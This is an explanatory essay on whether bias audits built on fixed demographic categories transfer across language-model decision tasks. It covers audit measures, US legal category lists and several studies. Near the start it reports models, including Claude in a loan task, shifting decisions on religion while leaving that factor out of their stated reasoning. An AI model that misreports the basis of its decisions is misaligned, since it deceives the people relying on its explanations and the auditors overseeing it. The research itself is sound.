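# Do bias audits built on fixed demographic categories transfer across language model decision tasks?

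## What a bias audit of a language model measures, and what transfer means

A bias audit of a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude tests whether the model's outputs shift systematically with a feature of the person or text it is judging. Auditors usually compare outputs for inputs that differ in that feature. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer and gave it two versions of an application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one version and approved the other, without citing religion in its written reasoning for either. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval.

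A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so one flipped decision is weak evidence of bias. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore ran the comparison on 2,500 loan applications and counted the flips in both directions. Claude approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, or roughly 90 extra approvals. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped mentioned religion as a reason. They call a factor like this an unverbalized bias because it shifts decisions but does not appear among the model's stated reasons.

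A bank could learn something about loans from this result, but it is less clear what an employer using the same model to choose whom to interview could learn. Lending and hiring are two decision tasks, meaning uses in which the model's output settles or ranks an outcome for a person. An audit result transfers if it predicts the result in another task. Whether it does depends on what the audit measured and which part of the result is supposed to carry over.

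### From résumés to language models

The loan test is a correspondence experiment, an audit that submits applications identical except for a signal of group membership and compares the outcomes. British researchers were testing for discrimination in this way by 1970. The best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), tested whether American employers treat Black and white applicants differently. Surveys could not settle this question, because employers see things about applicants that surveys do not record. Other researchers had sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but the paired actors were never exactly alike, and they knew what the study was for.

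Résumés avoid both problems. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Each résumé had either a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, or a distinctively African-American one, such as Lakisha Washington. Applicants with white names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American names needed to send about 15. Because they assigned the names at random, only the name could explain the difference.

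The name here is the cue, the signal that conveys a category to whoever decides. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names from Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They considered stating an affiliation with a minority group instead, but decided against it because an affiliation may convey more than race. They still note that, strictly speaking, their experiment measures the effect of how a name sounds. They also found that the racial gap was statistically indistinguishable across the occupations and industries they covered. This is early but narrow evidence on transfer, because every job was in sales, administrative support, clerical work or customer service, and the decision was always whether to call someone back.

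Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and kept the 801 that had both a résumé and a video interview, which they transcribed. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by replacing the name, pronouns, title and college. They then asked eight models to rate each candidate from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). To check that the models recognized these cues, they separately asked them to state each candidate's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. The models rated women moderately above men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately above white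 ones.

Audits of language models can be more precise than audits of employers. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under eight names, so auditors have to send different résumés and compare average outcomes. A language model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of earlier versions, so an auditor can change only the name and compare the results for each résumé directly.

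Auditors usually choose what to vary from a fixed list of categories, which they set before the audit and reuse unchanged in every task. Most of these categories are protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex or religion that the law restricts as grounds for decisions. A list can also include style categories, such as how formal an application sounds or how fluent its English is. One category can have many cues. For gender, Arcuschin and colleagues swapped pronouns in some tests, changed "Neil" to "Neila" in others, and elsewhere added explicit markers such as "male Director".

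### Two measures of the difference

Suppose a model judges 1,000 loan applications, each in two versions that differ only in the cue. It approves 500 when the cue signals group 1 and 400 when it signals group 2. The approval rates are p1 = 50% and p2 = 40%, and there are two common ways to compare them:

- group gap = p1 − p2 = 50% − 40% = 10 percentage points
- adverse impact ratio = p2 / p1 = 40 / 50 = 0.80

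The gap measures the net change in decisions. In this example, the model might have approved 350 applicants in both versions, 150 only as members of group 1 and 50 only as members of group 2. The cue or chance would then have changed 200 decisions, but the gap would be only 100 in 1,000, or 10 points, because the 50 changes in favour of group 2 offset 50 of the 150 in favour of group 1. The gap's sign depends on which group the auditor puts first, so anyone comparing tasks has to keep that order fixed.

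The threshold for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, from US employment guidelines issued in 1978. According to the EEOC (2024), the federal commission that enforces employment discrimination law, agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The invented lender's ratio is exactly four-fifths, and one fewer approval for group 2 would put it below the threshold. In a clearer example from Raghavan and Kim (2026), 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants succeed, so the ratio is 74% and the practice fails. Under the guidelines, the four-fifths figure is a rule of thumb. Smaller differences can count as adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if the numbers are small or special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual.

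Federal support for the four-fifths rule has weakened. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (liability for practices that affect groups unequally, whatever the intent) are unconstitutional. OPM, which manages federal personnel, then removed references to the 1978 guidelines from its own regulations. The opinion does not amend the underlying statute or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing interpretive parts of the guidelines, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Outside federal enforcement, computer scientists often use the four-fifths threshold as a test of fairness, and New York City's Local Law 144, in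 effect since July 2023, requires audits of hiring tools to report an impact ratio.

The choice between gap and ratio matters for transfer because tasks differ in how many people they accept. Bertrand and Mullainathan's rounded figures imply callback rates of about 10% and 6.7%, a gap of about 3 percentage points and a ratio of 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold. In a lending task where the model approves 80% of one group, the same gap gives a ratio of about 0.96. An auditor who tracks the ratio would report a failure on the first task and a clear pass on the second, while one who tracks the gap would report no change.

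When a model rates applicants, auditors must also choose whether to compare average scores, as Gaebler and colleagues did in their experiment, or to pick a cut-off and count everyone at or above it as selected. When they applied cut-offs to GPT-3.5's ratings of the real, unaltered applications, the group that did better changed with the cut-off. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants at a cut-off of 5, white applicants did better at 4, and the groups were close to parity at 3.

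### Real applicants and matched applications

That last exercise used real people, so its result means something different from a gap between matched versions. Black and white applicants to the Texas district may have differed in experience or in how well they interviewed. A ratio computed on them mixes the model's treatment of race with any differences already in the pool, and Gaebler and colleagues write that they could not separate the two from the ratio alone. Matched applications remove the pool differences because every version has the same qualifications. The estimates were also noisy, with only 801 people. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a later summary of the same research after it was extended to 11 models, describes the ratios as too imprecise for strong conclusions.

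Correspondence experiments can also miss disparities that a regulator may care about. If a hiring tool deleted names and pronouns before the model saw the application, an experiment that varied names would correctly find no gap. But the tool could still give one group lower scores because of jobs held, schools attended or turns of phrase. When Gaebler and colleagues stripped names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the real applications, the adverse impact ratios barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender from what was left.

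A ratio computed on real applicants measures whether groups fare differently when a particular tool screens a particular pool, while a gap on matched applications measures whether the cue itself changes the decision. The ratio can differ between employers even when the model is the same, so it is poorly suited to studying transfer. The matched gap is better suited, but it also depends on the applications. A cue can flip only a decision that was already close, so almost any model will show a small gap on a set of applications with few borderline cases.

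### A systematic shift and an unfair decision

Neither number establishes discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by a feature of the input, and distinguish it from normative bias, which is unfairness. In the religion result, for example, the shift of 3.7 points favoured minority applicants, and people who accept that figure can still disagree about whether the shift is unfair, and to whom.

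Style categories show more clearly that whether a gap counts as bias depends on the task. In the same loan task, Google's Gemma 3 27B approved applications 4.8 points more often when they suggested proficient English and 4.4 points more often when their tone was formal. A lender would struggle to explain how tone relates to repayment, but an employer hiring someone to write formal letters might want the model to consider it.

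US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional differential treatment because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, argue that an audit that varies names does not show disparate treatment, because it identifies the effect of a name and not of race, although they acknowledge that some legal scholars disagree. Such an audit may reveal disparate impact, but only if the difference lacks a sound justification. Their example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the Supreme Court faulted a company for requiring a high school diploma for promotion, because the requirement disproportionately excluded Black employees and the company could not show that a diploma was relevant to the job. A diploma might have been relevant to a different job. Similarly, a gap can carry over perfectly from one task to another, but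 its fairness has to be judged separately for each task.

### Four senses of transfer

People who say that an audit result "transfers" may be making any of four claims.

| Sense | What carries over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The list still contains the factors that matter | A list of race, gender and religion written for hiring also captures what sways loan decisions |
| Gap | The group gap keeps its sign and size | A model that favours women by 3 points in hiring favours them by about 3 points in lending |
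| Model order | Models keep their order from least to most biased | The least biased of seven models in hiring is also the least biased in admissions |
| Clearance | A pass in one task justifies a pass in another | A model that passed a hiring audit goes into lending without a new one |

One of these claims can hold while another fails. Suppose two models favour men by 2 and 5 points in hiring, and by 6 and 9 points in lending. The order of the models is the same in both tasks, but the gaps are larger in lending. A gap can also stay the same size while clearance fails. A 4-point gap satisfies the four-fifths rule if a model approves 80% of one group and 76% of another, but not if it interviews 10% of one and 6% of the other. Even if the gap for every category on the list is stable, coverage can fail because decisions in the new task depend on something the list omits, such as tone.

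Clearance is the claim that matters most in practice, because it decides whether anyone runs a second audit. It also needs the most support. Relying on it means assuming that the list is still adequate, that the gaps have not grown, and that the standard for passing suits the new task. The 1978 guidelines were cautious on this point. They let an employer with too few applicants of its own cite a procedure's impact elsewhere, but only if the procedure was used there "in the same manner in similar circumstances".

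Studies that seem to disagree about transfer are often testing different senses of it, and a single study can provide evidence both for and against transfer. Arcuschin and colleagues audited seven models in hiring, lending and university admissions. In all three tasks, the unverbalized gender gaps they detected favoured women, and the race and ethnicity gaps favoured minority applicants. This supports transfer of the gap, or at least of its sign. The style and language factors they found did not consistently reappear from task to task, which is evidence against coverage by any list of factors fixed in advance.

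Salinas and colleagues asked models for advice about named people, such as what to offer for a bicycle or what starting salary to propose. Names associated with Black women received the least favourable results overall, a pattern they describe as consistent across 42 prompt templates. They still recommend auditing at the point of deployment. Here too, the finding and the recommendation are compatible because they concern different senses of transfer. The 42 templates show a gap recurring across prompts, but the recommendation is about whether an audit done elsewhere is enough to clear a model for deployment.

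Distinguishing between the senses does not resolve every conflict. Salinas and colleagues found disadvantages for women and minorities where Gaebler and colleagues found advantages, and the two studies tested some of the same models. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, argues that such reversals can arise from the audit format, meaning whether the model rates one case, ranks several or divides a sum of money.

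## The case for one fixed list of categories in every task

An auditor can use the same list of categories for hiring, lending and admissions without expecting gaps of the same size in each. The law restricts the use of race and sex in many kinds of decision, regardless of how a model behaves. Buyers and regulators also need results they can compare across models. Fixing the list in advance keeps auditors from choosing categories after seeing the data, when they could find a gap almost anywhere. Some researchers also have evidence for the stronger claim that bias depends more on the model than on the prompt, so a gap in one task is a reason to suspect gaps in others.

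### What the law lists

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen job candidates, or employees up for promotion, unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires auditors to calculate selection rates for every race, ethnicity and sex category that employers report to the EEOC. Auditors must also cover combinations such as Black women, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. They compare the groups by impact ratio and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The statute sets these categories as a minimum, so auditors may test more.

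In lending, the list comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covered only sex and marital status when it passed in 1974. Congress lengthened the list in 1976, and the longer version is still in force, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator under the act.

| Category | New York hiring audits must report it | The credit act protects it |
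|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes, with ethnicity | Yes, with color |
| Sex | Yes | Yes |
| Race and sex combined | Yes | Not listed separately |
| National origin | No | Yes |
| Religion | No | Yes |
| Age | No | Yes, for anyone able to sign a contract |
| Marital status | No | Yes |
| Income from public assistance | No | Yes |
| Good-faith use of consumer credit rights | No | Yes |

The lists share race and sex but little else, partly because they serve different purposes. Local Law 144 sets the groups an audit must report, while the credit act sets the grounds a lender may not use. Federal employment law also protects religion, national origin and age, so a New York audit can omit attributes that an employer still may not consider.

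An auditor who used New York's list to audit lending would not test religion, and so would miss the 3.7-point gap that Arcuschin and colleagues found in Claude's loan decisions. The obvious fix is to merge the lists and test every entry in every task. Some entries make little sense outside lending, since an employer rarely learns whether an applicant has disputed a credit report, but testing a category that turns out not to matter takes little more than some extra runs of the model.

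Legislators already reuse lists in this way. The credit act covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", and CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* includes standards of creditworthiness, denial of credit, and servicing and collection among those aspects. Deciding whom to lend to and whom to pursue for a late payment are different tasks for a model, but the law prohibits using the same attributes in both. This is a good argument that a fixed list covers the attributes the law restricts, but it gives no reason to expect a model's gap in approvals to match its gap in collections. New York also limits how long an audit result remains valid, requiring a new audit within a year even for the same tool in the same job.

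The list of protected categories in credit law has been stable for fifty years, but the legal meaning of a gap between groups has just changed. In a rule published on April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed disparate-impact liability, which the credit rules called the "effects test". In *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), a complaint filed in May, the National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs argue that this contradicts decades of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and it took effect on July 21 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The last brief is due on January 12, 2027.

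For now, New York hiring audits include unintended differences in selection rates, while the CFPB holds that such differences in loan approvals do not by themselves violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. An auditor can use the same list of categories for both tasks but needs a separate passing standard for each.

A legal list of categories also has little effect if nobody checks the audits. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller concluded that New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 was "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

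### Comparisons between models and years

A fixed list of categories makes audit results comparable from year to year, and it lets a buyer compare two models. Suppose an auditor reports the largest gap found each year. Last year the auditor tested race and sex, and the largest gap was 2 points. This year the auditor added tone, and the largest gap is 5 points. The model may not have changed, because the added category alone could explain the increase.

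Bias benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that researchers put to one model after another, work on the same principle. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on three of them. One was the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which includes questions that the text doesn't settle, such as which of two unemployed people did not work hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information. Its open-ended writing about different social groups was similar in sentiment, and it treated the groups almost alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

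Scores like these are easy to compare, but a model at 98% can gain at most two points, so BBQ's ambiguous questions can barely separate GPT-4 from its successors. Bai and colleagues tested the same model with different questions and found stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, although BBQ covers mostly the same categories. Comparing models therefore requires fixed questions as well as fixed categories, and fixed questions distinguish models less well as the models improve.

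Official categories change too. On May 1, 2026, the CFPB dropped LGBTQI+ ownership and the finer breakdowns of race and ethnicity from the data that small-business lenders must report, so researchers will not be able to compare lending to those groups in that data.

### Protection against chance findings

An auditor who tests enough factors will find a gap by luck. Suppose a model treats everyone alike, and the auditor calls a gap real if chance would produce one that large only 5% of the time. For k unrelated factors, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

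1 − 0.95^k

If there are no real gaps and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at a 5% threshold is 23% for a list of 5 factors and over 99% for a search through 100. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of factors, which gives 1% for the list and 0.05% for the search. This keeps false alarms rare but makes real gaps harder to detect. To have the same 80% chance of catching a gap of a given size, the search needs about 60% more applications per factor. With 20 times as many factors, it needs about 32 times as many applications in total.

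Reusing the list also lets auditors check a result from one task against another. If an auditor tests one category in hiring and again in lending, on separate applications, chance alone would produce a significant gap in the same direction in both tasks only about once in 800 tries (0.05 × 0.025). A factor found once in an open-ended search lacks this support until someone tests it again. A fixed list also makes it harder for an auditor who wants to please a client to drop the categories on which the tool does badly.

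Small groups are still a problem with a fixed list. In a worked example in New York's rules, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Their impact ratio is 0.79, just under four-fifths, and one more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. Because they make up less than 2% of the people in the example, an auditor could exclude them. That would avoid reporting a noisy figure, but the group would go untested.

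Fixing the categories also leaves other choices open. Gaebler and colleagues found that the favoured group changed with the cut-off applied to the same GPT-3.5 ratings, so an auditor who fixes the list but tries several cut-offs is still searching. Auditors can search honestly by looking for factors in half of the applications and testing whatever they find on the other half. The statistical argument requires auditors to settle what they are testing before the final test, which they can do separately for each task.

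### Bias that survives a change of prompt

The stronger claim is that a model carries its biases from use to use. One version of it is the bias transfer hypothesis, that biases a model absorbs in training reappear after someone adapts it to a task. Earlier studies largely found that these biases do not carry over, but most of those studies tested older kinds of model that researchers retrained for each task. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) tested the hypothesis on four open models adapted only by prompting: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B.

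Their main test used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In half of them, the grammar settles whom the pronoun refers to, and in the rest the pronoun could refer to either person. In one, a flutist asks a drummer "if she liked the composition". The researchers first had the model complete a statement about whom "she" refers to, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two occupations. They then turned the same sentence into a multiple-choice question with "Unknown" as a third option, and asked it with and without worked examples.

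They measured bias separately for each of 40 occupations:

- selection bias = how often the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male − how often it does so when the pronoun is female

If a model picked "nurse" in 20% of the relevant sentences with "he" and 70% of those with "she", its selection bias for nurses would be −50 points. The model's overall bias is the average of these figures, ignoring their signs. To measure transfer, the researchers correlated the 40 figures from sentence completion with the 40 from the multiple-choice questions, over five random runs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the paired figures lie on a rising straight line.

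The correlation was at least 0.94 in all four models, so occupations that leaned male in one setting almost always leaned male in the other. It was 0.98 when Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step before answering. Most prompts that told the models to avoid stereotypes barely changed the correlation. But when the prompt opened with a blunt counter-stereotype, such as a statement that all flutists are men, the correlation turned negative in three of the four models.

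Bias can change in size between tasks even when the correlation is high. Llama 3 70B's bias for each occupation kept its direction from sentence completion to multiple choice, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two, but its overall bias fell from 22.0 points to 9.9. An auditor who needs to know whether a gap is below a legal or practical limit would learn little from the correlation.

For categories other than gender, Sivakumar and colleagues used BBQ-lite, a version of the BBQ questions. The lowest correlation they report between completion and prompting was 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.79 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. These figures are weaker evidence than the gender result because they come from a single model and use a different measure, which compares how often the model picks a group in answer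 to negative questions with how often it does so for other questions.

A correlation is also less informative when a category has few groups. Age has only two in this test, old and non-old, so its correlation rests on two clusters of points and will be close to 1 whenever the groups keep their order and the runs vary little. A correlation of 0.98 across two groups is therefore much less informative than one of 0.94 across 40 occupations. The researchers list only the categories with statistically conclusive results, which excludes race, although race is on both of the legal lists above.

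The main results also contain an error. Both the preprint and the published paper print the same eight figures, to two decimal places, for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B without worked examples. The figures probably belong to Llama, because a separate table on that model repeats two of them. If so, Mistral's figures are missing. The conclusion about Mistral does not depend on that row alone, since the correlation was also 0.98 with worked examples.

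The larger limitation is that the study compares two ways of asking about the same sentences. Working out whom "she" refers to doesn't decide an applicant's outcome, and moving from sentence completion to multiple choice is a much smaller change than moving from hiring to lending. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that prompting erases what a model learned in training. If it did, an audit of one task would be unlikely to predict anything about another.

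### From word associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues came closer to the question of transfer by asking whether a model's associations predict its decisions. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair groups with words. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so they gave it a list of words and told it to write one of two group labels next to each. The score adds up how stereotypical the words are for each group:

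- association bias = share of group A's words that fit the stereotype of A + share of group B's words that fit the stereotype of B − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 had to assign "girl" or "boy" to each of 14 school subjects. It assigned "girl" to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities subjects, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

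For each stereotype they also wrote a matching decision task. In one, the model invented profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. An unbiased model would make the stereotypical choice half the time. They ran both tests on eight models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude 3. The tests covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, using over 33,000 prompts.

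On average across the models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes showed bias in the word test and 19 did in the decision test, with 17 showing bias in both. Bias against Asian and Hispanic names appeared only in the decision test, and bias related to Buddhism and body weight appeared only in the word test. An auditor who relied on the word test would have correctly flagged most of the list but missed the bias against Asian and Hispanic names in the models' decisions.

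The models' bias rankings on the word association test only partly matched their rankings on the decision test. Alpaca-7B and Llama2Chat-7B, two small models, were among the least biased on both. Larger models tended to have stronger word associations, but size had no clear relation to bias in decisions.

To measure the link directly, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tests in a single prompt, one after the other. A one-point rise in association bias, the full range from no bias to complete stereotyping, multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7 (logistic regression coefficient 0.986, 95% confidence interval 0.753 to 1.219). If a model with a score of 0 discriminated in half of its decisions, a model with a score of 1 would discriminate in about 73%, and one with a score of 0.43, the score from the school subjects, in about 60%. The association is clear but too weak for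 an auditor to predict individual decisions with much confidence.

The design may also exaggerate the link. GPT-4's answers to the word test were still in its context when it made the decision, so it may have stayed consistent with them. An employer's prompt would not contain such answers. The decisions also used the same groups and themes as the word test, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may make the decisions less realistic. They conclude that a bias test predicts decisions better when it resembles them more closely.

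That conclusion is compatible with a fixed list of categories, but it weakens the case for a fixed set of questions. An auditor could keep race, sex and religion on the list for every task and still write new applications for each one. Arcuschin and colleagues did something similar for race and gender. The gaps they found ran in a consistent direction across hiring, lending and admissions, which is more direct evidence for a fixed list than pronouns or word associations can provide.

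## The case for a separate audit for each use

Bai and colleagues' results support using tests that resemble the decision being audited. Some researchers go further and argue that auditors should examine each use of a model directly. These researchers can accept that the law protects race and sex in many tasks, but they object to inferring a model's behaviour in one use from its score on a general test or in another use.

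### Bias inside a model and bias in an application

Researchers had this argument before chatbots existed, about earlier language software that represented each word as a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. They could measure bias in the numbers alone, for example by checking whether "he" lay closer than "she" to the names of certain occupations. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) compared such intrinsic measures with extrinsic measures, which capture the bias of a system that uses the embeddings for a task. They tested two tasks, working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech, and found no correlation between the two kinds of measure. Cao and colleagues (2022) found intrinsic measures similarly uninformative about extrinsic bias in 19 models, mostly variants of BERT and GPT-2, which adjust a word's numbers to its context.

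Employers and banks would not use any of these models to judge applicants today. Retraining a model like BERT for each task could also add or remove bias, so the older results may not hold for models that need only a prompt.

### Benchmarks compared with stories, personas and exercises

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether a standard benchmark predicts how current models behave in realistic use. They call such benchmarks "trick tests", because the scenarios are contrived to draw out a simple link between a group and an answer. Theirs came from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. The prompt is an occupation followed by "is", as in "accountant is". They added up the probabilities that the model gave to 11 male words and to 11 female words as the next word, then scaled the two sums to total 1. They did this for 40 occupations, half of them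 with a female majority, and calculated three measures:

- neutrality = average of (male probability − female probability), ignoring the sign
- skew = the same average, keeping the sign
- stereotype = average of (probability of the occupation's majority gender − probability of the other gender)

Suppose a model gives the male words 0.8 for "carpenter" and 0.2 for "nurse". Its neutrality score is 0.6, its skew is 0 and its stereotype score is 0.6. A model that gives the male words 0.8 for both occupations also has a neutrality score of 0.6, but its skew is 0.6 and its stereotype score is 0.

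The researchers then had the models write three kinds of text about people in the same occupations: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users (personas), and short paragraphs for people learning English. Each model wrote at least 30 texts for each combination of occupation and use. A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and the researchers put the shares of male and female texts into the same three formulas.

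Seven models have results on both the benchmark and the writing tests: three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. The table gives the rank correlation between the benchmark and each use, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both and −1 means the order is reversed.

| Use | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
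| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Among the three Llama models, the 13-billion-parameter version was the least biased on all three benchmark measures, but it was the least biased in only three of the nine evaluations of real uses, the same number a random pick would average. Among all seven models, the model chosen by benchmark score was never the least biased in those nine evaluations. A random pick would have been the least biased in one or two of them on average, and in none about a quarter of the time.

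In the preprint, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) measured stereotypes with the WinoBias pronoun sentences. The published version instead takes all three measures from the "accountant is" task, which makes them easier to compare. It also adds GPT-4 and Mixtral to the writing tests and reaches the same conclusion.

These results show that the benchmark is a poor guide, but not that it is useless. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually miss a true correlation of 0.5. For two of the measures, Lum and colleagues also treat the model with the lowest skew as "least biased" even when the skew is negative, so a model that wrote almost entirely about women would beat one that wrote equally about women and men.

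The negative result is more convincing because the benchmark and the writing tests were also uncorrelated when compared occupation by occupation in the Llama models. Together with the high correlations that Sivakumar and colleagues found, this suggests that bias is much more consistent across changes in question format than across changes in what the model has to write.

Results from one realistic test did not predict results from another either. Averaged over the three measures, the rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. This is evidence against using one realistic audit in place of several. However, all three uses involve writing about imaginary people, and none involves a decision about a real person.

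Newer models have made the old benchmarks even less useful. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) report that recent models have saturated the well-known bias tests, most of which measure whether a model can recognize stereotypes. Yet every model they studied generated harmful associations.

### Nine domains on one scale

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to decisions. It tested eight models on twelve datasets from nine domains, and weighted each domain by how much harm a biased output could do, based on whether the harm is reversible, how quickly it occurs and whether the people affected are vulnerable.

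| Domain | Weight | What the bias score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (2 datasets) | 3 | Change in accuracy when a question states the patient's gender and ethnicity; drop in accuracy when it contains a misleading cue |
| Law | 3 | Spread in accuracy between groups of real court cases |
| Recruitment | 3 | Share of decisions that change when the résumé states gender and ethnicity |
| Mental health (2 datasets) | 3 | Change in accuracy when the prompt states the writer's group |
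| Education | 2 | Difference in difficulty between explanations chosen for different learners |
| Film recommendation | 2 | Overlap between the lists with and without the user's group |
| Translation | 2 | Difference in accuracy between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences |
| News summaries | 1 | Differences in wording, names included and names invented |
| Chatbots (2 datasets) | 1 | Stereotyped answers on BBQ; sentiment and toxicity of free text |

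To put such different measurements on one scale, they compare each model with the other seven. For a measure where lower is better:

- z = (model's bias − average bias of the eight models) / standard deviation across the eight
- dataset score = 1 / (1 + e^z)
- HALF score = 100 × sum of (weight × dataset score) / sum of weights

The recruitment test gave the eight models 500 pairs of real job descriptions and anonymized résumés, with and without a phrase such as "Arab female software engineer". Claude 4 changed its decision in 9.1% of cases. The average across the models was 18.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.8, so Claude was 0.92 standard deviations below the average, which gives it a score of 0.71. A model with average bias scores 0.5, and higher scores are fairer. Claude's six scores in the severe domains add up to 3.57, its three moderate scores to 1.88 and its three mild scores to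 1.86. Each severe score has a weight of 3, each moderate score 2 and each mild score 1, for a total weight of 27. Claude's HALF score is therefore 100 × (3 × 3.57 + 2 × 1.88 + 1.86) / 27, or about 60.5. The published figure is 60.66, and the difference is due to rounding in the dataset scores.

Mekky and colleagues conclude that bias "does not transfer predictably" between domains. LLaMA 3B, for example, scores 0.87 in education but 0.16 in film recommendation. Their scores also show whether a general benchmark such as BBQ would have ranked the models correctly for a decision task.

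| Model | BBQ | Recruitment | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA 3B | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA 1B | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

Across the eight models, BBQ has a rank correlation of 0.83 with recruitment and −0.70 with law. Choosing a model by its BBQ results would therefore have worked well for an employer but badly for a court. Only the recruitment correlation is statistically significant, because the threshold with eight models is about 0.74 in either direction.

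Both figures depend on the three LLaMA models, which rank last in BBQ and recruitment and first in law. Without them, the correlation with BBQ falls to 0.24 for recruitment and −0.05 for law. These correlations are also fragile, since using unrounded data to break two ties changes them to 0.50 for recruitment and −0.20 for law.

The LLaMA models also look fair on the legal task partly because they do poorly on it. The task is to read a case from the European Court of Human Rights and list the articles that the state violated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the LLaMA models average between 12 and 26, while the other five average between 42 and 68. Scores that low leave little room for a large gap between groups. LLaMA 1B's score differs by 2.5 points between Eastern European and other defendant states, and o4-mini's differs by 10.6 points, but each gap is about 20% of the model's average.

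The models' fairness rankings on recruitment and law are nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.92 across all eight models and −0.97 across the five stronger models that remain when LLaMA is excluded. This is weaker evidence than it appears that fairness in one decision task is a poor guide to fairness in another. With five models, a correlation that strong in either direction arises by chance about one time in twelve for any given pair of datasets. Twelve datasets make 66 pairs, so chance alone would produce five or six such correlations on average.

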